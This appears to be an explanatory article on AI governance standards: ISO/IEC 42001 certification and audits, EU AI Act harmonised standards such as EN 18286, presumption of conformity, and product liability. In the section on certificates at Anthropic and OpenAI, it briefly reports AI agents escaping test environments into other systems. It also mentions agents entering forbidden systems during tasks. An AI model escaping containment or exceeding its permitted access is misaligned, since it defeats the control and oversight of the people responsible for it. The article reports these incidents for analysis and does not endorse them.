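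Evidence about the process is most useful when an assessor can follow it from end to end. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to link each hazard to a control that reduces it, and each control to a test of whether it works. If the developers listed "marks people down for career breaks" as a hazard, the assessor should be able to find what they changed and how they tested the change. A missing link is a clear warning, but a complete chain is weaker evidence than it looks because the final test may be easy to pass. The same steps can also produce a good model from one set of data and a bad one from another.

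### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation, as do those of EN 18286 on quality management. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells its customers that ISO/IEC 42001 has its requirements in clauses 4 to 10 and its AI-specific controls in Annex A.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify interested parties and set the boundaries of the management system |
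| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have managers review them |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements, and deal with their causes |

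The planning clause requires the organisation to consider consequences for individuals and society as well as for itself. The employer's analysis would therefore have to cover the 200 rejected applicants, which partly answers the JRC's complaint about international standards. But the employer would still decide how much harm to them was acceptable.

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, covering matters such as data, suppliers and information for users. The organisation first uses its own risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, then checks them against the annex to make sure that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each control. It can leave out a control that its risk assessment shows to be unnecessary and add controls of its own. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard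 "does not mandate specific AI controls".

The controls also leave many decisions to the organisation. One requires the organisation to document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and to specify criteria for doing so. Suppose one seller of hiring software allows a gap of one percentage point between the software's error rates for women and men, and another allows ten. Both can conform if they follow their own criteria. An auditor could object to the ten-point limit if it contradicted the seller's own fairness policy, but the standard sets no numerical limit for the auditor to cite.

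No single threshold suits every use, so Bisconti and Galisai propose a second layer of standards that would add thresholds for particular sectors to the general test methods. Without that layer, a hospital can learn from a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that the supplier has criteria, but it still has to find out what they are.

### The auditors and the audit cycle

Certifiers of any kind of management system follow the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for auditing AI management systems (ISO, 2025). IEC (2025) says the new standard is meant to support the "competence, consistency and reliability" of certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, explains that certification of AI management systems is a new market and so needs specific criteria for the competence of the people working in it.

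ISO/IEC 42006 covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, the use of outside experts and the scope of certificates. Its annex on audit time is normative, which should make it harder for a certifier to win customers by offering a very short audit. Several well-known certificates predate these rules, including the first ones announced or received by AWS (November 2024), Anthropic (January 2025) and Microsoft (March 2025). Their auditors had the general standard to follow, but no international standard yet specified what an auditor of AI management should know.

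An initial audit has two stages. The auditors first review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready, then check how it works in practice. According to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, the certificate then lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Certifiers can also carry out special audits and can suspend or withdraw a certificate or reduce its scope.

AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings". According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, the auditor who recertified Microsoft's Copilot assistant reviewed areas such as governance, data management and human oversight, and recorded no non-conformities and no suggestions for improvement. These are good results, but the auditor was judging the management system, so they don't mean that Copilot gave no harmful answers.

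Auditors also look at samples. Suppose a company has 200 AI projects and its staff skipped the bias check in ten of them. An auditor who picks ten projects at random has about a 59% chance of missing all ten. A sensible auditor would choose the riskiest projects instead, and repeated audits make lapses easier to catch, but auditors can still find no problems at a company that has had a fair number of lapses.

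### Rules against presenting it as a product certificate

Accreditation bodies forbid companies to present a management system certificate as a product certificate. NABCB (2026), which accredits certifiers in India, bars the use of its symbol or the certifier's on packaging, labels or publicity in any way that suggests either body has approved a product, process or service. If a company breaks this rule, its certifier must act, and may withdraw the certificate after repeated breaches. If the certifier does nothing, NABCB may suspend or withdraw the certifier's accreditation.

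Certifiers pass similar rules on to their clients. NQA wants "no ambiguity" about what it has certified, and bars its marks from products and packaging. LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) for Auditdata, a Danish company, warns that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". ISO does not issue certificates, so any claim that a system is "certified by ISO" is wrong.

Companies' marketing is often less precise. Google (2024) told customers that ISO/IEC 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". A reader could take this to mean that someone examined Gemini and found it responsible. The wording goes beyond what an audit of a management system can establish, though whether it breaks any rule depends on the terms that Google's certifier sets. It would be accurate to say that Google has a certified system for managing its work on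 Gemini.

### How to read a certificate

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is a good certificate to practise reading. A-LIGN, a certifier, issued it to Automation Anywhere, which sells software that automates office work.

The first thing to check on a certificate is who issued it, because anyone can print one. The accreditation body ANAB publishes warnings about false claims, including one about a quality management certificate that carried ANAB's symbol although ANAB had never accredited the issuer. In the UK, the Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation* reports that certifiers are concerned about the growing number of organisations offering certification without accreditation. Readers can look up the issuer with the accreditor, and an international database, IAF CertSearch, lists many certificates.

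A-LIGN's scope statement lists all of Automation Anywhere's AI-based automation products, including features that use models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud services. The certificate therefore covers how Automation Anywhere manages its use of those models, but not how OpenAI or Google trained them, even though much of the software's behaviour comes from that training. A-LIGN also gives the company's roles, "AI Provider and AI User", and names one site, the head office in San Jose.

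Auditdata's certificate is for the same standard but has a very different scope. It covers the company's use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes. A customer who cared about AI features in an Auditdata product would have to ask whether this wording includes them.

The controls a company left out are harder to find, because both certificates identify the Statement of Applicability by version and date but don't reproduce it. Automation Anywhere's statement is version 1.2, from June 2025. A customer should ask for the statement and the reasons for each exclusion.

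Auditdata's last on-site audit was on 2 April 2026. Its certificate runs until 8 April 2029, and the first surveillance audit is due by April 2027. If the company starts using a new model in May 2026, the certificate would remain valid even though almost a year could pass before an auditor looks at how the company manages that model.

In the small print, A-LIGN writes that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the organisation's products, processes or services are certified, whether or not they are in scope. The disclaimer covers processes, so even a certificate whose scope includes development doesn't confirm that the developers of each product followed every step.

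### Certificates at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by ANAB, issued the certificate, so its source is credible. Anthropic called it "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" to identify, assess and mitigate risks. This kind of audit can support that claim, except for the word "comprehensive". Anthropic also hoped that the certificate would assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety", which is much harder to audit.

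The announcement doesn't state the certificate's scope, and neither does an Anthropic help page that lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the company's API. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard only in general terms. The exact scope wording is in the certificate itself, which Anthropic offers through its Trust Center.

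OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states that the management system covers OpenAI's "consumer and business AI products and models", and lists the company's roles as AI producer and AI provider. The table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows how scope varies by product under other frameworks. For example, three security and privacy frameworks cover ChatGPT Enterprise, but only two of them cover ChatGPT Business. The table doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001.

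In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other systems, as Reuters reported in December. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether either company's certificate covered that testing. In OpenAI's description, "models" and "AI producer" could include models still under development, but "consumer and business" suggests models that customers already use. Anthropic's public pages give even less detail.

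Even if the certificates covered the testing, the incidents wouldn't prove that either company had failed to conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard doesn't forbid incidents, but it requires an organisation to respond when something goes wrong with its management system, look for the cause and check that the correction worked. The incidents also don't prove that the auditors were careless, since the auditors may never have sampled the arrangements for containing agents.

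However, Anthropic had announced its certificate the year before these disclosures. A company can evidently hold one and still have agents escape, so the certificate does not show that they won't. It would be more informative to know what happened afterwards, such as whether the companies traced the causes and the certifiers carried out special audits. Certifiers keep most client records confidential, so outsiders may learn only whether a certificate is still valid.

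### Measuring a system's behaviour

Other standards deal with AI systems themselves. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, specifies ways to measure how well a machine-learning model sorts things into classes. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, covers the use of formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. For a classifier *f*, an input *x* and a maximum change *ε*, a typical robustness property is:

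*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

This property means that no change of size *ε* or less to the input alters the classification. If *x* is a medical scan, a proof of the property covers every version of the scan altered by *ε* or less, which is far more than a laboratory could test one at a time. But the proof applies only to that scan and that size of change, and a scan from a different machine may differ by much more than *ε*. The property also does not establish accuracy, since a model that always misses a particular tumour would still satisfy it.

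Many models don't give identical results on every run, so Bisconti and Galisai suggest measuring how stable a model's properties are. A laboratory would fix the software versions and random settings for a first measurement, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results changed. For example, a hiring system's error rate might have to stay between 1.8% and 2.2% across repeated runs, even if individual applicants sometimes get different answers.

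Raza and colleagues evaluate an agent's whole sequence of actions, including its plans, tool use and recovery from mistakes, rather than only its final answer. An agent that tried to enter a forbidden system before finishing its task may look fine to someone who sees only the finished work. In their framework, an agent that waits for confirmation less than 80% of the time in a test can't score more than 1 out of 4 for oversight. Such a test measures whether agents stay within their limits much more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, but Raza and colleagues have not yet validated their framework in practice.

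### A facial emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed one AI system, improved it and then reassessed it. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a visitor's expression and the film on the screen changes in response. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which is a detailed questionnaire on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

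In earlier work, they had applied the catalogue to RIOT's original software, EmoPy, and found several shortcomings. Nobody was actively developing EmoPy any more, so they rebuilt its model as closely as they could and used the copy as a baseline. They then enlarged the model, changed how they trained it, added a third collection of photographs and labelled the faces by gender, race and age.

| | Baseline | Improved model |
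|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy on four emotions | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its predictions | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The baseline model was right more than half the time, but its entropy of 1.38 shows that it was almost completely undecided. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities *p* over the possible answers, using the formula −Σ *p* ln *p*. With four emotions, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.386, which a model reaches when it gives each emotion 25%. Autischer and colleagues discovered how undecided the baseline was only when they tested it, because the existing documents reported only accuracy.

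They count the rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability, which is only partly right. Ideally, a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The baseline's confidence was about 27 points too low, whereas the improved model's seems to be about 10 points too high, assuming its confidence and accuracy figures come from the same images. The two models' accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the improved model's data included the third collection, so part of the gain could come from easier photographs.

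The improved model passed on reliability and fairness. Its accuracy was above the minimum of 60%, a threshold that Autischer and colleagues don't justify. It was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, and it ranged from about 62% for African-American faces to nearly 70% for Caucasian ones, a gap that they considered acceptable. (These groups are themselves estimates, because they used software to label the faces.)

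For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61%, below the 60% minimum. Autischer and colleagues passed the model anyway, because they couldn't find more training data and older people aren't the installation's main audience. They add that other uses would require a fix before certification. The decision is defensible for an art installation, where a misread face leads to the wrong film scene, but it would be hard to defend in a care home. A reader who saw only "passed on fairness" wouldn't know about the low accuracy for older people.

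The study has other limits. Autischer and colleagues assessed their own system. They covered two of the six dimensions and, for lack of time, left out others with a similar level of risk. They tested the model on collections of photographs, with artificial shapes standing in for hats and headscarves, rather than on visitors to the installation. They stress that passing an assessment under the catalogue doesn't amount to compliance with the AI Act.

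Even so, the assessment found problems that someone could act on, such as missing demographic data and poor results for blurred images. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might have found none of them. An organisation using the baseline model could have passed such an audit if it had a documented process and the model met the organisation's own criteria.

### Why the organisation still matters

EmoPy's history is also a good argument for management system standards. The first assessment found faults, but Autischer and colleagues could only record them because nobody was developing the software. Fixing faults requires somebody with the authority, information and time to do it.

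Suppose a rejected applicant complains that an employer's hiring system misread her qualifications. To investigate, the employer needs a record of which version of the model ranked her and what information it received. Someone has to be responsible for answering the complaint, and if she is right, the developers need a way to keep the next version from repeating the mistake. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to put these arrangements in place before anybody complains, which even an excellent bias test would not do.

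Tests also go out of date when developers update a model or its users change. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation and to keep monitoring the system between evaluations, which only a functioning organisation can do. They concede that such requirements don't "solve AI safety in the abstract", but argue that the requirements let people compare systems, notice when one gets worse and hold providers to their claims.

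This is a reasonable case for requiring management systems, but a weaker one for relying on the certificate alone. Whether certified organisations do better is an empirical question. The employer choosing a hiring system should also ask for error rates by group for the version it will use.

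## What conformity counts for in law

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no special status under the EU AI Act. A company can show it to a regulator, who decides how much it proves. Meeting a European harmonised standard can count for more, because the Act then presumes that the company also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company selling a hiring system therefore needs to know which requirements the standard covers, and on what grounds a regulator or a court can still rule against the company.

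### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard gets its legal effect in six steps:

1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. The committee JTC 21 writes a draft. Commission officials attend as observers, in a process that the European Ombudsman wants to be more transparent.
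3. National bodies comment and vote at the public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. If the committee skips the second vote under the October 2025 exception, CEN-CENELEC plan to deal with the comments in the standard's next version.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Companies can now follow it, but it doesn't yet give them any presumption.
5. The Commission checks whether the text accurately reflects the Act.
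6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

Skipping the second vote could therefore give legal effect to a text with known faults, because an error that a national body finds at the enquiry may stay in the standard until the next version. The Commission's check is the main safeguard against this. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The presumption lasts only while the standard is cited, so CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, advises users to check the Journal's list often.

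### What the presumption does

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only to the extent that the standard covers them. The presumption can be rebutted, and the European Commission explains that it moves the burden to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

Suppose an authority suspects that the seller of a hiring system trained it on unrepresentative data. Without a harmonised standard, the seller has to justify its choice of data with its own evidence. If the seller has followed a cited standard on data quality, the authority has to show that the seller misapplied the standard or that the data doesn't meet the Act's requirements anyway. This is an advantage for the seller, especially against an authority with little time or expertise, but it doesn't change the data or the system's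 errors.

Harmonised standards can also spare a provider an outside assessment. The Act lets sellers of hiring systems assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard, but a provider of certain biometric systems can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, sets a similar condition for makers of products such as lifts or toys that contain high-risk AI. If the law on their product lets them avoid an outside assessor by following standards, that option is open only if they have also applied standards that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Not enough cited standards exist yet for anyone to meet this condition.

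A company can therefore claim the presumption without any independent body having examined its system, and the first outsider to examine it may be an official investigating a complaint.

### The youth centre with cracked floors

The Court of Justice explained the limits of such a presumption in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). The building company James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. James Elliott spent more than €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier. Irish law required the stone to be of merchantable quality, and a harmonised standard covered this type of stone.

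The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how the standard affected the dispute. The Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body writes it, because its citation gives it legal effects. The same reasoning later supported the 2024 ruling on public access to the toy standards.

But the Court also ruled that the presumption didn't decide the contract dispute. To let companies sell products across borders, EU construction law presumed that those meeting the standard were fit for use. The Irish courts still had to decide under Irish law whether the buyer had received stone of merchantable quality.

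The case concerned an older law on construction products, so its result doesn't automatically apply to AI, but its reasoning seems to apply too. If an employer buys a hiring system that rejects half of the good candidates, the seller can't defeat a contract claim just by citing a presumption that exists for regulators. The employer would still have to show that the contract promised something better.

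### When the standards don't arrive

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, in an implementing act, and a provider who meets them gets the same presumption.

Two conditions must hold. First, either no standards body accepted the request, or the standards missed the deadline, don't fulfil the request, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. Second, no harmonised standard for the requirements concerned has been cited in the Journal, and none is expected to be within a reasonable time. The AI standards have missed their deadlines, which satisfies the first condition. The second is more doubtful for any standard that has reached a public enquiry, because the Commission may reasonably expect to cite it soon.

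Common specifications would put more pressure on providers than harmonised standards do, because a provider who doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. They would also make it clearer who is responsible for choices about bias or acceptable risk, since the Commission would adopt them under a procedure that involves the member states. But the Commission would lose some of JTC 21's practical knowledge and would probably need many of the same experts to help write the specifications.

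Common specifications, the fallback for standards, were also late. The European Union regulation of July 2026 lists the delayed availability of both among its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, is the first harmonised standard to complete the process. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

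In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC define quality as a set of characteristics that "fulfils regulatory requirements", and note that this differs from the idea of quality in ISO 9001, which includes customers' expectations. The draft's definition also differs from the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness, which depends on stakeholders' expectations.

The draft also uses the harm-based definition of risk and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. This largely avoids the problem with TR 24028, whose definition of safety could protect a manufacturer's objectives.

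A provider that follows the draft has to:

- work out which legal requirements apply to each AI system and write a strategy for meeting them
- name people responsible for the quality system, the risk management system and the approval of measures against risk
- turn the legal requirements into system requirements that someone can verify or validate
- plan tests with numerical limits or other suitable criteria for accepting the results
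- check suppliers of data, models and services
- control changes, monitor systems after sale, report serious incidents and correct failures

For the hiring system, this would be more useful than a general promise to be fair. The seller would have to set a passing result before testing, complete the validation before sale, and keep the evidence. The seller would also remain responsible for any training data that another company supplied.

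The draft requires "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures" but leaves the provider to choose them. As with ISO/IEC 42001, one provider could therefore allow a much larger gap than another between the error rates for women and men. An authority may find the larger gap unlawful, but it would have to base that finding on the Act rather than on a limit in the standard.

The wording about consultation is weaker still. Under the relevant clause, the provider "should consider" consultation, and "should" marks a recommendation. A seller of hiring software can therefore conform to this clause without consulting any workers, even though CEN-CENELEC, in an example illustrating the clause, call it "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" when developing a system to recruit or manage workers.

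### Which duties the presumption covers

Each harmonised standard for the Act has an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to articles of the law. A provider gets no presumption for an article that isn't in this table. In the draft of EN 18286, the main entries are as follows (the published standard numbers some clauses differently):

| Duty in the AI Act | Clauses in the draft | Limit |
|---|---|---|
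| Article 11(1), first sentence: technical documentation | 8.7.1 | Covers only this sentence of the documentation duty |
| Article 17(1)(a): strategy for compliance | 4.4, 9.3 | |
| Article 17(1)(b)–(d): design, quality control and testing | 8.3, 8.4 | |
| Article 17(1)(f): data management | 8.5 | Covers procedures, not the data requirements in Article 10 |
| Article 17(1)(g): risk management | 8.1 | Applies only if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
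| Article 17(1)(h)–(i): monitoring and serious incidents | 9.4, 9.5 | |
| Article 17(2): adjusting the system to the provider's size | None | Not covered |

Other rows cover the rest of Article 17(1), including record-keeping, resources and communication with authorities. The draft also listed Article 72, on monitoring after sale, but the final version reportedly does not.

The presumption therefore covers the duty to have a quality management system and part of the duty to document each AI system. It doesn't cover the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15, human oversight in Article 14, or data quality in Article 10.

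Even for documentation, Annex ZA covers only part of the legal requirement. It lists the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date, but not the next part, which requires the documents to demonstrate that the system complies. A provider could therefore get the presumption of conformity for having a current file and still have to prove that the file demonstrates compliance.

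The presumption in the risk management row also requires the provider's risk management system to comply with Article 9. The Commission hasn't yet cited a standard for that article, so the provider must first establish compliance some other way.

Suppose the hiring system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, and the seller has the test plan, named manager and complete records that EN 18286 requires. The seller can rely on the presumption of conformity if an authority challenges its quality management system, but has to defend the hiring system's accuracy and training data without it.

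The Act's wording makes even this position less certain. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the section that sets requirements for high-risk systems. According to a recital in the European Commission's revised request, these requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in the next section, on the duties of providers. Read literally, Article 40 would cover the sentence on documentation but not the quality management duty, which is the main subject of EN 18286. The 2026 amendments support a wider reading, because they require the Commission to request further standards that help companies gain a presumption for both sections. A court would probably prefer that reading, since the literal one would leave the citation of EN 18286 with almost no effect.

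Publicity for the standard has described its scope less precisely. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", although the announcement correctly singles out Article 17. BSI announced the British edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", which a buyer could easily take to mean the whole Act, including its requirements for accuracy and human oversight.

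### Why the EU didn't use ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission rejected adopting ISO/IEC 42001, even though this would have saved time and European standards bodies often adopt international standards. It did so because the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives for AI, whereas a provider under the Act has to meet objectives set by law.

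The two standards still have a lot in common. A comparison in the draft of EN 18286 pairs most of its clauses with clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, including those on planning, management and support. Two parts have no counterpart in that table: the strategy for regulatory compliance, and the clause on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. (The second gap is a little smaller than it looks, because the draft takes its text on correcting failures largely from ISO/IEC 42001.)

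A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has much of the organisation it needs for EN 18286. It can reuse its training records, internal reviews and assignment of duties, but it would have to add a strategy for regulatory compliance and link its procedures to the requirements for each high-risk system. The certificate wouldn't give it a presumption of conformity, even for the work it had already done.

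### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a first deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development.

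Several of the missing standards existed as drafts for comment. The CEN-CENELEC draft on risk management went to enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026) are July editions of the drafts on logging and cybersecurity, respectively.

| Subject | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft from May |
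| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, July edition |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, July edition |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development |

As of October 2025, the first part of the trustworthiness framework was supposed to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The title of the 2026 draft mentions only logging. Splitting up a difficult standard may help the committee finish the easier part, but it leaves providers waiting for guidance on human oversight.

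JTC 21 has published other documents in the meantime. Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards and 35 in development, but many of these serve other purposes. One, for example, sets out the competence that professional AI ethicists need. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much of the Act the standards cover.

The delay has changed the law itself. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July and brought it into force on 27 July, six days before that date. It gives late standards as one reason for the postponement and slow progress in setting up national authorities as another. There are two new dates:

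- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Job applicants have to wait another 16 months for the protection of these duties because a committee was late with standards that the law didn't strictly need. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and CEN-CENELEC's own draft describes the Act's essential requirements as written to support assessment even without one. The postponement is still easy to defend from a provider's point of view, because a small company would find it expensive to interpret the Act alone and then discover a year later that the standard requires something different.

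Some applicants will wait longer for the protection of the new duties. If a seller lawfully puts one unit of a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to private employers without meeting those duties, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption saves companies from having to rebuild existing products, but it also gives them a reason to put off major improvements.

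### General-purpose models

The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write them, according to the European Parliament briefing. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice.

The Commission presents the code as a practical tool similar to a harmonised standard, and providers can rely on it to show how they meet their obligations. But under the European Union regulation, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission, which enforces these rules, doesn't have to start from the assumption that a provider following the code complies. It would still be awkward for the Commission to reject adherence to the code as evidence without a good reason, because it has already endorsed the code as a tool.

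The presumption is therefore missing for the models that many other AI systems depend on. If a company builds a hiring system on a large language model, the company's conformity to EN 18286 does not show whether the model's developer met its own obligations.

### Compliant systems that still present a risk

Article 82 of the Act covers high-risk systems that comply with the law but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest that the law protects. If a national authority finds such a system, it must require the company responsible to remove the risk, and it can set a deadline. The provider must correct all the affected systems it has made available in the EU, and the Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

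Suppose a hiring system that analyses video interviews meets every requirement of the Act. A year after its release, researchers discover that it gives low scores to people with a rare speech disorder, whom the developers had reasonably left out of their tests because they couldn't find enough recordings. The authority can accept that the system complies and still require the seller to fix it, if it finds that the system threatens the right not to suffer discrimination.

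Under Article 82, an authority can act against a system even if it fully complies with the Act, so a seller can't rely on conformity to EN 18286 alone, which is a much weaker condition, to prevent such action. The EU's general rules on consumer products similarly let an authority act against a dangerous product even if it meets the relevant standards.

A seller that followed the rules will still usually be in a better position than one that didn't, and may avoid a fine. Article 82 also depends on somebody discovering the risk. An authority can't act until it hears about the speech disorder, so people may be harmed for years first.

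### Liability for defective products

A regulator can order a company to fix its system, but an injured person usually wants compensation. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

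A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the drug-dosing software from earlier gives a patient a dangerous dose even though its maker met every applicable standard. Conformity may help the maker, but it doesn't decide the case, because the court can consider the software's foreseeable uses, how the maker presented it and the effect of any learning after sale, as well as the relevant safety requirements.

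If the patient shows that the software failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the software was defective, and the maker has to rebut that presumption. The court does not presume that compliant software is free of defects.

A maker can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. This defence will seldom help a maker who followed a harmonised standard, because such standards are voluntary and the maker could have chosen a safer design. In most cases a maker can also defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A standard is weak evidence for that defence if researchers published the problem while the committee was still drafting the standard.

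Conformity could even help the patient. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. A maker that follows EN 18286 will have test plans, results and records of changes to disclose. If they show that the software failed a test and the maker released it anyway, they will help the patient's case more than the maker's.

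The 200 wrongly rejected job applicants would get little help from this directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and certain damage to property and data, but not the loss of a chance at a job. They would have to use other law, such as the rules against discrimination. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make some claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

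### Following industry practice

Common-law courts reached a similar position long before AI. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and most tug owners at the time didn't supply one. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device and that courts "must in the end say what is required".

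Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. If every seller of hiring software tested only for average accuracy, a court could still find that a reasonable seller would have compared the software's accuracy for women and men, since the comparison takes little work once the data is available.

A written standard deserves more weight than a habit because its drafters have at least discussed the risks and national bodies have voted on the text. American courts generally treat compliance even with a safety statute as relevant but not conclusive, unless the legislature makes it conclusive. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the English High Court rejected a claim over a broken hip implant, brought under a statute based on the 1985 directive, not the common law of negligence. The judge treated compliance with standards and regulations as evidence in the manufacturer's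 favour, but not as an automatic defence.

Companies can fairly complain that they may follow the best available standard, pay for an audit, and still lose to a claimant whose expert thinks of an extra precaution after the accident. Treating conformity as a complete defence would make their costs easier to predict. But companies help to write the standards, so they would be helping to set the limits of their own liability. They would also have less reason to fix a danger that the standards committee had missed.

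### Defences in US states

Laws in some US states offer a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the NIST framework, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count as one. A company can also avoid liability without following a framework if it finds the violation through testing or outside feedback.

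The defence is of limited use to the seller of the hiring system. The Texas act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. A seller whose system accidentally rejects three times as many women as men may not have violated the act, and so may not need the defence. The defence also doesn't protect the seller from claims under other laws, such as federal employment law.

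Colorado's AI act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, would have offered a defence with stricter conditions. A company would have had to discover and cure the violation, comply with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and prove all this to the attorney general. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026 while it considered changes, so the 2024 text may not reflect what a company can rely on now.

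Under the EU presumption, an authority has to disprove conformity with the duties in Annex ZA, whereas a company in Colorado would have had to prove that it qualified for the defence. The EU also ties its presumption to particular clauses that the Commission has checked, while the state laws refer to whole frameworks, which makes "compliance" hard to judge. Two companies could follow the NIST framework, make opposite decisions about the same system, and both have a case for the defence. The Texas defence can also change without a vote in Texas, because the act refers to the latest version of NIST's profile.

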